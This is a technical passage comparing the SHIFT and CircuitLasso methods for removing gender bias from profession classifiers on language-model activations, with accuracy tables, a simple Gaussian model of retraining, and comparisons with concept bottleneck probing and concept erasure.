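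People can also misjudge features that look clear. The raters often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. In the biographies, someone might label a feature "nursing" because its top passages all describe nurses, without noticing that it responds only to the word "she". A second annotator would catch some of these mistakes, and so would editing a passage to see what switches the feature off.

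### CircuitLasso

CircuitLasso, which Yin and colleagues published in 2026, replaces steps 1 to 3 with a single regression. It takes the SAE coefficients at one layer, averages them over the tokens of each biography to get a vector *z*, and predicts the profession *y* from them:

minimise over A: L(y, A · z) + λ Σ |Aᵢ|

L is the usual classification loss and Aᵢ is the weight on feature *i*. The second term, also used in lasso regression, penalises the absolute size of the weights, which drives most of them to zero or close to it. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Yin and colleagues tested several values on a different task, in which a classifier built on the small language model GPT-2 judges whether sentences are grammatical. A λ of 0.00001 worked best. It lowered accuracy on the training sentences from 99.4 to 95.7 per cent but raised accuracy on new ones from 71.1 to 72.8 per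 cent. With this value, 82 per cent of the weights were below 0.01 in absolute value.

Yin and colleagues then rank the features by |Aᵢ| and identify the gendered ones by hand. To interpret a feature, they collect the words that activate it strongly in many texts, guess its meaning and test the guess by changing a text. In the grammar task, one feature was active on words ending in "-self". Its value on "himself" in "He said that himself was hungry" was 1.35, and fell to zero when they replaced the word with "him" or "he". For the biographies, they zero the gendered features and use the same regression to classify from the rest.

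The method doesn't need indirect effects because the classifier takes the features as direct inputs. Zeroing feature *i* changes the classifier's score by exactly Aᵢzᵢ, its weight times its activation, but the ranking uses only the weight. A feature with a weight of 10 and an average activation of 0.01 therefore ranks above one with a weight of 1 and an average activation of 0.5, even though the first moves the score by an average of 0.1 and the second by 0.5. A person who inspects only the top of the list could miss a pronoun feature that has a modest weight but is active in almost every sentence. Yin and colleagues multiply the weight by the activation to explain a single decision, and one could rank features the same way, using average activations over a dataset.

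In the biography experiments, CircuitLasso uses only one layer and the label, so it doesn't find a circuit. Yin and colleagues describe this part as a demonstration of usefulness, not a test of multilayer circuits. The method can find a circuit by also regressing each layer's features on those of the layer before. On 17 benchmark tasks with known circuits, it got an average of 3.16 connections wrong, compared with 2.98 for a leading method based on interventions.

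The main advantage they claim is speed. These are their running times, without the time a person spends inspecting features:

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, seconds | 257.6 | 371.2 | 908.4 |
| CircuitLasso, seconds | 36.5 | 47.2 | 107.4 |
| SHIFT's time divided by CircuitLasso's | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.5 |
| Features selected by SHIFT | 49 | 65 | 71 |
| Features selected by CircuitLasso | 41 | 55 | 59 |

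CircuitLasso runs each biography through the model once, without a backward pass, and then solves a regression. The regression's running time depends on the number of biographies and features but not on the model's depth. SHIFT needs repeated forward and backward passes, and its speed disadvantage grows slightly with model size. Retraining the classifier adds 99 to 148 seconds for SHIFT and 18 to 25 seconds for CircuitLasso.

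Even on Gemma-2-9B, CircuitLasso saves only about 13 minutes of computation. If a person needs two minutes to judge each feature, reviewing the 71 features from SHIFT takes 142 minutes and reviewing the 59 from CircuitLasso takes 118, so the shorter list saves 24 minutes, more than the faster computation does. Computation speed would matter more to someone who repeats the search many times or uses a much larger model.

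SHIFT also needs SAEs for every layer it searches, while CircuitLasso needs one SAE for the biographies. In the first version of their paper, which covered only Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues called SAE training the main bottleneck for larger models. They trained each Pythia-70M SAE on about 2 billion tokens. Public collections like Gemma Scope make this training unnecessary, but only for the models they cover.

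In the table, Yin and colleagues' SHIFT selects 65 features in Gemma-2-2B, more than the 46 in the whole circuit that Marks and colleagues found, so the two teams must have run the search differently. In Pythia-70M it selects 49, but the accuracy Yin and colleagues report for SHIFT is identical to what Marks and colleagues got by ablating 55, so the running time and the accuracy probably come from different runs.

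### Accuracy without retraining

Marks and colleagues report these scores on the balanced set, in per cent. P and G are again profession and gender accuracy, *a* is accuracy on people who fit the stereotype, and *b* is accuracy on those who don't.

| Model | Classifier | P | G | Worst group | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| | Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 99.3 | 24.3 |
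| | SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| | Feature skyline | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 92.8 | 84.2 |
| | Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| | Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 | 99.6 | 35.8 |
| | Random features ablated | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 | 99.6 | 35.0 |
| | SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 74.5 |
| | Feature skyline | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
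| | Neuron skyline | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 | 99.4 | 30.8 |
| | Oracle | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 94.4 |

Yin and colleagues add CircuitLasso and the largest model to the comparison. Their Gemma-2-2B figures differ from those above even for the original classifier, so the two tables are best read separately.

| Model | Classifier | P | G | Worst group | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 50.1 | 75.8 | 90.6 | 90.4 |
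| Gemma-2-2B | Original | 69.6 | 79.5 | 4.1 | 99.1 | 40.1 |
| | SHIFT | 72.8 | 51.6 | 43.7 | 74.4 | 71.2 |
| | CircuitLasso | 77.5 | 50.7 | 50.5 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| | Oracle | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Original | 70.8 | 78.2 | 23.4 | 99.0 | 42.6 |
| | SHIFT | 77.1 | 52.8 | 67.9 | 79.9 | 74.3 |
| | CircuitLasso | 81.5 | 50.3 | 69.8 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| | Oracle | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

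Gender is no harder to remove from the larger models, although ablation, judged by P alone, works very well on Pythia-70M and rather poorly on the Gemma models. SHIFT reduces the gap between *a* and *b* from 74.8 to 8.0 points on Pythia-70M (an 89 per cent reduction), from 63.8 to 3.0 on Gemma-2-2B (95 per cent) and from 56.4 to 5.6 on Gemma-2-9B (90 per cent). After CircuitLasso, the gap is below 1.5 points on every model.

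The difference is in *a*, which falls from 99.3 to 92.5 per cent in Pythia-70M but from 99.6 to 77.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Some fall is unavoidable. The original classifier gets nearly all the stereotypical cases right because it can use gender to predict the answer. A classifier that uses only profession will do worse on them, and the oracle indicates how much worse. On Pythia-70M the oracle's *a* is 92.4 per cent, practically the same as after SHIFT, so the ablation lowered *a* only by removing the shortcut. On Gemma-2-2B the oracle's *a* is 95.6, and SHIFT is 18 points below it. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT is 16 points below the oracle.

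So on the Gemma models, the ablation damaged the classifier's use of the intended feature, profession. It didn't erase the information, since retraining on the ambiguous set brings Gemma-2-2B back to 95.0 per cent. CircuitLasso also falls below the oracle's *a*, by 17 points on Gemma-2-2B and 14 on Gemma-2-9B, even though it ablates features directly in the classifier's input and doesn't disturb any later layer.

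In the first version of the paper, Marks and colleagues wrote that the ablation step provides most of SHIFT's improvement. The published version, which adds results for Gemma-2-2B, drops that statement and notes that ablation harms performance on Gemma but not on Pythia.

CircuitLasso's P is higher than SHIFT's by 2.0, 4.7 and 4.4 points on the three models, in order of size. This is weak evidence that CircuitLasso selects better features, because it starts from a different classifier, which takes SAE coefficients as input instead of activations. Yin and colleagues don't report that classifier's score before ablation. They attribute the advantage to the finer control that SAE features allow, rather than to how CircuitLasso finds them.

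Some of the worst-group figures also conflict with P and G if the four groups are equal in size. For the feature skyline's figure on Pythia-70M to be correct, another group would have to score at least 105 per cent. CircuitLasso's figures on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B have the same problem. In any case, the worst-group figures for SHIFT and CircuitLasso on Pythia-70M (76.0 and 75.8) are too close to show which method is better.

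### What the skylines add

Marks and colleagues conclude from the feature skyline that SHIFT picks the best or nearly the best features to remove. The two have the same P on Pythia-70M, but on Gemma-2-2B the skyline's P is 4.8 points higher and its *a* is 7 points higher. The skyline chooses its 43 features from the same circuit of 46, so it can differ from the human selection in at most three features. A few points of accuracy therefore depend on which three features remain, and misjudging even one can noticeably lower accuracy.

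The skyline also doesn't show whether ablating 43 features was too many, because it has to remove the same number as the person did and so always keeps three. A fairer upper limit would let the number vary. One could restore features one by one, in order of their effect on gender accuracy, and see whether *a* recovers before the gap between *a* and *b* returns.

The neuron skyline does much worse on the larger model. In Pythia-70M, ablating 55 neurons raises *b* from 24.5 to 52.3 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 neurons lowers *b* from 35.8 to 30.8 per cent, and worst-group accuracy falls from 18.2 to 5.6 per cent. These neurons had the largest effect on gender accuracy, but ablating them makes the classifier rely on gender more. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that the same neurons also help to recognise professions.

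The small number of ablated neurons is also a more serious limitation in the larger model. In the grammar experiments, it took about 50,000 neurons to account for half of Gemma-2-2B's performance, over 30 times as many as in Pythia-70M. The number of SAE features needed to account for most of the performance grew only about fivefold, to 500. If the biography experiments are similar, the result of ablating 43 neurons is weak evidence about the effect of ablating a few thousand.

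### Tracing a poor score to its cause

If G is still well above 50 per cent after ablation, gender information is reaching the classifier by some other route. The search may have missed features because it underestimated their effects or because they duplicate each other, or the person may have kept a gendered feature by mistake. The information may also be in the SAE's error term, which SHIFT leaves in place. At the layer that the Pythia-70M probe reads, the SAE accounts for 88 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving 12 per cent in the error term. One can't simply delete the error term, because removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model in Marks and colleagues' grammar experiments.

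CircuitLasso's classifier never receives the error term, and its G is closer to 50 than SHIFT's on all three models (50.1, 50.7 and 50.3 per cent, against 54.0, 51.6 and 52.8 for SHIFT). Some gender information remaining in the errors could explain this, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Training a gender probe on the error term alone would test this explanation directly.

If G is close to 50 but *a* is far below the oracle's, as in both Gemma models, the ablation has removed something the task needs. One possible cause is a feature for female nurses, which carries information about both gender and profession. Zeroing it reduces reliance on gender but also removes evidence about profession.

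*a* is the accuracy on new biographies of the kind in the ambiguous set, so unlike *b*, it can be measured without any male nurses or female professors. Someone using SHIFT on a real problem would therefore see Gemma-2-2B's accuracy drop from 99.6 to 77.5 per cent and know that something had gone wrong. They could also compare the professors with the nurses in that data to see whether the classifier now favours one profession. But without an oracle, they wouldn't know how much of the drop to expect from losing the shortcut. They also couldn't choose features by maximising *a*, because the classifier with the highest *a* is usually the one that still uses gender.

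## Retraining the classifier after ablation

After SHIFT, the Gemma classifiers barely use gender but are far less accurate than their oracles. SHIFT's optional last step, retraining the classifier, closes most of that gap without new data. Marks and colleagues keep the ablated features at zero, run the same ambiguous set of biographies through the model to get new activations, and retrain only the linear probe, using the original labels. Yin and colleagues retrain the classifier in the same way for CircuitLasso, where it takes SAE coefficients directly as input.

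### Why it works, and when the bias returns

The labels are as ambiguous as before, so any improvement must come from the changed activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs that automates SHIFT, notes that a linear classifier trained on data with ambiguous labels learns both gender and profession.

A simple model shows how the weight on each depends on how clearly the activations express it. Reduce each biography to two numbers, one for profession and one for gender. For female nurses they average *p* and *g*, and for male professors −*p* and −*g*. Around these averages each number varies independently along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier then weights the two numbers in the proportion *p* to *g*. A female nurse scores p² + g² on average and a male nurse only p² − g², with a standard deviation of √(p² + g²) for both. Accuracy on people who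 fit the stereotype (*a*) and on those who don't (*b*) is therefore

a = Φ( √(p² + g²) )

b = Φ( (p² − g²) / √(p² + g²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below *t*. The table shows what happens when profession alone would give 95 per cent accuracy (p = 1.645) and different amounts of gender information remain. All figures are in per cent.

| *g* | Accuracy at guessing gender from what remains | a | b | P | G |
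|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 95.7 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 84 | 97.3 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 98 | 99.5 | 30.9 | 65.2 | 84.3 |

The last row resembles the original Gemma-2-2B classifier, which has a P of 67.7 and a G of 81.9. One can also solve the two equations for *p*, using the *a* and *b* of each original classifier, to predict the accuracy of a classifier that uses only profession. The predictions are 93.0 per cent for Pythia-70M, 95.9 for Gemma-2-2B and 94.3 for Gemma-2-9B. The oracles score 93.0, 95.0 and 95.7, so this simple model is a reasonable guide.

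Ablation therefore doesn't have to remove every trace of gender. If what remains reveals gender 69 per cent of the time, P falls by about one point after retraining, but at 84 per cent P falls by almost six points and *b* falls to 81 per cent.

Retraining can also increase the weight on spurious features that the ablation missed. Khani and Liang prove this for linear regression and give an example with two spurious features, each with a weight of 2/3. When they remove one and refit, the weight on the other rises to 1. In the biographies, a classifier retrained without the feature for "she" could likewise put more weight on a feature for female first names.

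### What retraining achieves

The table lists scores on the balanced set after ablation and retraining, in per cent. The last column gives the change in P from retraining alone. Both results are listed where the two teams ran the same method on the same model.

| Model | Classifier | P | G | Worst group | a | b | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | SHIFT | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 91.1 | +4.6 |
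| | CircuitLasso | 94.2 | 50.6 | 88.7 | 94.8 | 93.6 | +3.7 |
| | Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 93.6 | |
| Gemma-2-2B | SHIFT (Marks and colleagues) | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 | 97.4 | 92.6 | +19.0 |
| | Oracle (Marks and colleagues) | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 | 95.6 | 94.4 | |
| | SHIFT (Yin and colleagues) | 94.2 | 52.4 | 92.4 | 96.6 | 91.8 | +21.4 |
| | CircuitLasso | 95.1 | 52.8 | 92.9 | 97.9 | 92.3 | +17.6 |
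| | Oracle (Yin and colleagues) | 95.1 | 50.2 | 91.7 | 95.3 | 94.9 | |
| Gemma-2-9B | SHIFT | 96.0 | 51.3 | 90.3 | 97.3 | 94.7 | +18.9 |
| | CircuitLasso | 96.9 | 50.5 | 91.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 | +15.4 |
| | Oracle | 95.7 | 50.0 | 90.5 | 95.7 | 95.7 | |

On all three models, the retrained classifier comes within a point of its oracle's P or exceeds it. The share of the improvement that comes from ablation rather than retraining varies widely with model size. On Pythia-70M, SHIFT raises P by 31.2 points, of which ablation contributes 26.6. On Gemma-2-9B, it raises P by 25.2 points, of which ablation contributes only 6.3. Comparing the models before retraining would therefore greatly understate how well SHIFT works on the larger ones.

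Retraining also makes the choice of method matter less. CircuitLasso's lead over SHIFT shrinks from 4.7 points to 0.9 in Yin and colleagues' runs on Gemma-2-2B, and from 4.4 to 0.9 on Gemma-2-9B. The two teams' results for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B differ by 0.8 points, so a 0.9-point lead is weak evidence that either method is better.

Some reliance on gender comes back on Gemma-2-2B, where the gap between *a* and *b* grows from 1.4 to 5.6 points for CircuitLasso, and from 3.0 to 4.8 for SHIFT in Marks and colleagues' runs. For SHIFT, the gap shrinks from 8.0 to 4.0 on Pythia-70M and from 5.6 to 2.6 on Gemma-2-9B. The simple model allows for both outcomes. The old weights were learned when gender was the clearer signal, so they may give too much weight to what remains of it, and retraining then reduces that weight. If the old weights happened to make no use of what remains, retraining makes the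 classifier use it.

Retraining after linear concept erasure can also restore both accuracy and some of the bias. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) applies three erasure methods, SAL, LEACE and SPLICE, to all 28 professions in *Bias in Bios*, with and without retraining the last layer. It measures bias as the gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly identifies their profession. SAL lowers accuracy from 81.3 to 78.4 per cent, and retraining restores it to 81.5. LEACE lowers the gap from 14.2 to 12.1 points, but retraining raises it to 13.1, which reverses about half of the reduction. Retraining also reverses about half of SPLICE's reduction, while SAL's gap falls slightly. The training data include men and women in every profession, which should discourage reliance on gender somewhat, a protection the ambiguous set lacks.

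### Scores above the oracle

CircuitLasso and SHIFT both beat the oracle that Yin and colleagues call an upper bound. CircuitLasso beats it by 1.2 points on both Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-9B, and SHIFT beats it by 0.1 points on Pythia-70M and 0.3 points on Gemma-2-9B.

The smaller differences are probably noise. If two classifiers are tested on the same *N* biographies, and exactly one of them is right on a share *d* of these, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about √(d/N). With 2,000 biographies and a *d* of 5 per cent, that is half a percentage point. A lead of 0.1 or 0.3 points would then be less than one standard error, and a lead of 1.2 would be more than two. This is only a rough guide because the sizes of the test sets are unknown.

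A longer training run or a different layer might well also produce a better oracle. Marks and colleagues train the oracle for a single pass over the data, using the layer they picked for the original classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, that was the layer where the original classifier generalised worst.

The debiased classifier and the oracle also differ in their training data and inputs. The number of male nurses limits the size of a balanced training set but not of the ambiguous one, so the debiased classifier may have been trained on more biographies. On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso's classifier also takes tens of thousands of SAE coefficients as input, while the oracle's score matches the one Marks and colleagues got from 512 activations. An oracle trained on the same SAE coefficients would be a fairer reference for CircuitLasso. In one run reported in *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias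 Bias in Bios*, a probe on another model's embeddings scored 92.7 per cent after training on biased data without gendered words, while the oracle scored 89. Matching the oracle therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has reached the best possible accuracy, since the oracle's score can be almost four points too low.

Average accuracy can also hide a difference between groups. On Pythia-70M, both debiased classifiers have a higher P than the oracle but lower accuracy on their worst groups (89.0 and 88.7 per cent, against the oracle's 91.9).

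### Why the Gemma models might need it more

Neither team tests why ablation damages the Gemma classifiers and hardly affects Pythia-70M's. There are at least three plausible hypotheses:

- **Lost profession information.** Some of the ablated features may have carried evidence about profession as well as gender. Since retraining restores accuracy, other features must carry enough of the same evidence, but the old classifier gave them too little weight.
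- **Displaced activations.** Zeroing dozens of features may produce activations unlike any that the later layers or the classifier saw in training. Gemma-2-2B has many more layers in which such a disturbance could grow. This can't be the whole explanation, because CircuitLasso's accuracy also drops on Gemma, and no later layer runs after its ablation.
- **A shifted threshold.** As suggested earlier, zeroing features may move every score towards one profession while the cut-off stays where it was.

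For a classifier that reads the features directly, one can separate the threshold shift from the rest. Let wᵢ be the weight on feature *i*, zᵢ its value and z̄ᵢ its average. Zeroing a set of features subtracts

Σ wᵢzᵢ = Σ wᵢz̄ᵢ + Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − z̄ᵢ)

from the score. The first sum on the right is the same for every biography, so it only moves the threshold. The second varies between biographies and contains the information that the ablation removes. If features for "he" and "she" are both in the set, their contributions to the first sum partly cancel. A set consisting mostly of female features would push all scores towards "professor" when zeroed. Such an imbalance could differ between models for reasons unrelated to their size.

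The published scores for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B fit a shifted threshold well. Its P is 76.0 per cent, its G 51.5 and its worst group 50.0. These accuracies would produce exactly those figures:

| | Favoured profession | Other profession | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who fit the stereotype | 100 | 55 | 77.5 |
| People who don't | 99 | 50 | 74.5 |

The lower row follows from the published figures, but only the average of the upper row does, so this is a reconstruction consistent with those figures and not a measurement. A threshold shift alone could also explain the full size of the drop. If a classifier separates the professions with 95 per cent accuracy, moving its threshold by 1.6 standard deviations changes its accuracy to 99.9 per cent on one profession and 52 per cent on the other, which averages 76. Yin and colleagues' run of SHIFT on the same model has a similar pattern, with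 a P of 72.8 and a worst-group accuracy of 43.7.

Gemma-2-9B doesn't fit this explanation. SHIFT's P there is 77.1 per cent, close to the smaller model's, but its worst group scores 67.9. If a shift had caused the whole drop from the oracle's level, the less favoured profession would average about 54 per cent, and the worst group could score no higher. Since both groups in that profession score at least 67.9, the favoured profession averages at most 86.3. If the classifier's scores for the two professions follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold would raise P only to about 78 per cent. The same calculation for CircuitLasso gives at most 84 per cent, up from 81.5. The two Gemma models may therefore need retraining for different reasons, although both lose a similar amount of accuracy.

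### Testing the hypotheses

The test is to refit the classifier in stages. First keep all the weights and refit only the intercept, the constant that sets the threshold, on the ambiguous set. Then refit all the weights. Finally, repeat the experiment with mean-ablation, which sets each feature to its average over the ambiguous set instead of zero. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern:

| Hypothesis | Refitting only the intercept | Mean-ablation without refitting | Refitting all weights |
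|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Restores nearly all accuracy | Restores nearly all accuracy | Adds little more |
| Displaced activations | Restores some | Restores much of it | Restores the rest |
| Lost profession information | Restores little | Restores little | Restores accuracy through other features |

For CircuitLasso, mean-ablation is the same as zero-ablation with Σ wᵢz̄ᵢ added back to the intercept, so it can't distinguish a shifted threshold from displaced activations. Mean-ablation is more informative for SHIFT, where the later layers run on the ablated activations. The choice between zero and mean mattered in Gemma-2-2B, where *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* found that the two implicate different attention heads (parallel units within a layer) as the source of one SAE feature.

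By this reasoning, refitting the intercept should recover most of the lost accuracy on Gemma-2-2B but only about one point for SHIFT on Gemma-2-9B. If it does work on Gemma-2-2B, it would also be safer than retraining all the weights, because a new intercept can't increase the weight on leftover gender information, as full retraining seems to have done on that model.

A shifted threshold would also affect scores on *SAEBench*, which rates an SAE by the classifier's accuracy directly after ablation. An SAE that separated gender from profession perfectly could still get a low score if zeroing the gender features moved the threshold.

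### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Even with a freshly trained classifier, removal can do harm. Khani and Liang work out exactly when, for the same kind of noiseless linear regression as in the example from the first section. The target is y = θ·z and the spurious feature is s = β·z, where *z* holds the intended features. Let Π be the projection onto the directions of *z* that occur in the training data, and Σ the covariance of *z* in the group on which one tests the classifier. Write U = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π) for the part of that covariance in directions absent from training. Then define

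w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

r = βᵀUθ / βᵀUβ

Here *w* is the weight that training gives to *s*, and *r* is the weight that would minimise the group's error. Using *s* changes the error by βᵀUβ · w(w − 2r), so removing it raises the error exactly when *w* lies between 0 and 2r. This means *s* helps when its weight has the right sign for the unseen directions and is less than twice the ideal size.

Because *r* depends on the group, removal can help one group and harm another. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = z₃ = 0. The model predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃ with *s* and 2z₁ without it. Removing *s* therefore harms a group whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps one whose members differ mainly in z₃.

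Khani and Liang find similar effects in a small neural network trained on 1,000 photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell whether someone wears lipstick, and the spurious feature is whether they wear earrings. These are the average accuracies over 50 runs, in per cent:

| Group | Share of photographs | With the earrings feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
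| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |
| All photographs | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 |

Removal lowers overall accuracy by a percentage point, but this depends on how common each group is. If the four groups were the same size, average accuracy would rise from 73.3 to 77.6 per cent. Removal can therefore raise accuracy on a balanced test set, like the one for the biographies, even when it lowers accuracy on the original mix of cases.

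The theorem only partly applies to the biographies. It compares a classifier trained with the spurious feature to one trained without it, so it can't explain the drop on Gemma before retraining, when the classifier still has its original weights. It also requires directions that the training data don't cover. A probe on Pythia-70M's 512 activations has few or no such directions if the ambiguous set contains several thousand biographies. CircuitLasso uses 32,768 features for the same model, so it probably has many. But CircuitLasso's penalty favours sparse weights, so it may not produce the solution that Khani and Liang analyse. In another of their experiments, which used pairs of handwritten digits, the difference between the two classifiers shrank as they added training data.

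In one special case, which resembles the ambiguous set, the target is an exact multiple of the spurious feature in both the training and the test data, and removing the feature can never lower the error. Gender and profession match in this way in new biographies of male professors and female nurses. On these biographies, SHIFT with retraining scores 97.4 per cent on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 99.6 per cent for the original classifier.

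## Checking whether simpler methods do as well

After retraining, SHIFT and CircuitLasso are about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data. But both need SAEs and a person to judge dozens of features. Comparing them with simpler methods shows whether the extra work gives better results, and whether that depends on model size.

### Similarities to named concepts

Concept bottleneck probing allows the classifier to see only how close a biography is to each of a few concepts that a person has named. For Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords. Ten relate to nursing and medicine, such as "hospital" and "triage", and ten to academic life, such as "tenure" and "dissertation". They ran each keyword through the model and took the activation on its last token at the penultimate layer. These vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction, so they subtracted the average of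 the 20 from each, which gives a vector cⱼ for keyword *j*. A biography with average activation *h* then becomes 20 cosine similarities:

zⱼ = (h · cⱼ) / (|h| |cⱼ|)

A logistic regression trained on the ambiguous set predicts profession from these numbers. Apart from the offset, its score is

Σ uⱼzⱼ = (h / |h|) · Σ uⱼcⱼ / |cⱼ|

where the uⱼ are the learned weights. This is still a linear probe on the activation, but its weight vector has to be a combination of the keyword vectors. Because the 20 vectors add up to zero, they cover at most 19 of the 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, and the classifier can use gender only as far as it shows up there. Some of it probably does, for instance if the vector for "nurse" has female associations.

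The method needs neither an SAE nor examples of male nurses. The person using it has to know what the task is about, but not what the spurious feature is. Marks and colleagues also tried other versions, such as computing the similarities for each token before averaging. They subtracted the average only from the keyword vectors because that worked better, but they don't say which data they used to decide this. If it was the balanced set, the published score is slightly too favourable.

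### Probing a few SAE features

Sparse probing fits a linear classifier that may use only *k* SAE features:

minimise over w: L(y, w · z), with at most *k* non-zero weights

Trying every set of *k* features would take too long, so researchers usually rank the features first, for example by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. Like SHIFT's search, this ranking can't separate gender features from profession features on the ambiguous set, so using few features is not enough to remove gender.

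Yin and colleagues call their version *k*-sparse probing on SAE features in the main text, but their appendix describes it as a linear probe on SAE features with the irrelevant ones zeroed. The appendix description fits the results better, because the classifier's gender accuracy on Pythia-70M is only 58.0 per cent, compared with 87.4 for the original classifier. But zeroing the irrelevant features requires the same human judgement as CircuitLasso, and the method would then differ from retrained CircuitLasso mainly in how it limits the weights. That difference does not readily explain why its accuracy on Pythia-70M is 10 points lower than retrained CircuitLasso's.

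All nine scores end in .0 or .5, compared with 18 of the other 63 scores in the same table, so Yin and colleagues may have rounded the nine to the nearest half point. They also don't report *k* or the number of features they zeroed. These results are weaker evidence than those for concept bottleneck probing.

The way features are chosen can also matter. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) compared choosing SAE features to ablate in Gemma-2-9B by their contribution to the model's output with choosing them by correlation. Ablating the features that contributed most reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise which names belong to which group. For stereotypes about education, ablating the correlated features worked better, and ablating those that contributed most increased overall bias. A method that works for gender and profession may therefore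 fail on another pair of attributes.

### Scores at three sizes

These are Yin and colleagues' results on the balanced set, in per cent. P and G are profession and gender accuracy, as before.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck probing, P | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| Concept bottleneck probing, G | 60.1 | 50.2 | 50.0 |
| Concept bottleneck probing, worst group | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
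| Sparse probing, P | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| Sparse probing, G | 58.0 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| Sparse probing, worst group | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| Retrained SHIFT's lead in P over concept bottleneck probing | 9.8 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| Retrained SHIFT's lead in P over sparse probing | 9.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

SHIFT's lead over both methods shrinks with each step up in size. On Gemma-2-9B, both do slightly better than retrained SHIFT on the worst group, where SHIFT scores 90.3. SHIFT's lead of 1.0 or 1.3 points in P is also not much larger than the 0.8-point difference between the two teams' results for retrained SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B. On the largest model, a list of keywords does almost as well as a search through SAE features.

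Concept bottleneck probing falls short for different reasons at different model sizes. On Pythia-70M, it correctly classifies 93.4 per cent of the people who fit the stereotype but only 73.2 per cent of the others, so it still relies on gender. On Gemma-2-2B, both figures are about 90 per cent, compared with about 95 per cent for the oracle, so the classifier hardly uses gender but misses some of the information about profession. On Gemma-2-9B, most of this remaining gap disappears.

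Width may explain part of the improvement. Twenty keywords span at most 19 of 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B and 19 of 3,584 in Gemma-2-9B, so a gender direction unrelated to the keywords would overlap with them less than in Pythia-70M. Larger models may also represent "tenure" or "triage" more precisely. One could separate these explanations by replacing the keywords with 20 unrelated words and checking whether G falls with size in the same way.

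Concept bottleneck probing also seems easy to reproduce. The two teams' scores for it on Gemma-2-2B differ by 0.1 points, compared with 3.2 points for SHIFT before retraining.

### Erasing gender from the activations

Concept erasure starts from gender labels instead of a list of concepts. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) trace the method to 2016 work that used principal component analysis to remove gender from word embeddings.

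Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from *h*. If its weight vector is *w*, the method removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

h′ = h − (w · h / |w|²) w

It then trains a new gender classifier on h′ and repeats the process until the classifier does no better than guessing. A single round is only guaranteed to remove the direction its classifier used. Each further round removes another direction, which may also carry information about profession.

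LEACE, published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, needs only one step. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of women and men, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance of the activations. Then

h′ = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Afterwards, the average activation is the same for women and men, and no linear classifier can predict gender with a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. Among all linear edits with this property, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. The guarantee holds for the data used to compute δ and Σ. It doesn't cover non-linear classifiers or later layers of the model, which may still reconstruct gender. For the biographies, one would therefore apply LEACE at the layer the probe reads.

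Gender and profession labels coincide in the ambiguous set, so erasure needs gender labels from outside it. Within the set, δ is the same vector for both labels, so using LEACE to erase gender is the same operation as using it to erase profession, and a linear classifier trained on the result cannot learn to predict profession. Iterative nullspace projection has the same problem, because its gender classifier is also a profession classifier.

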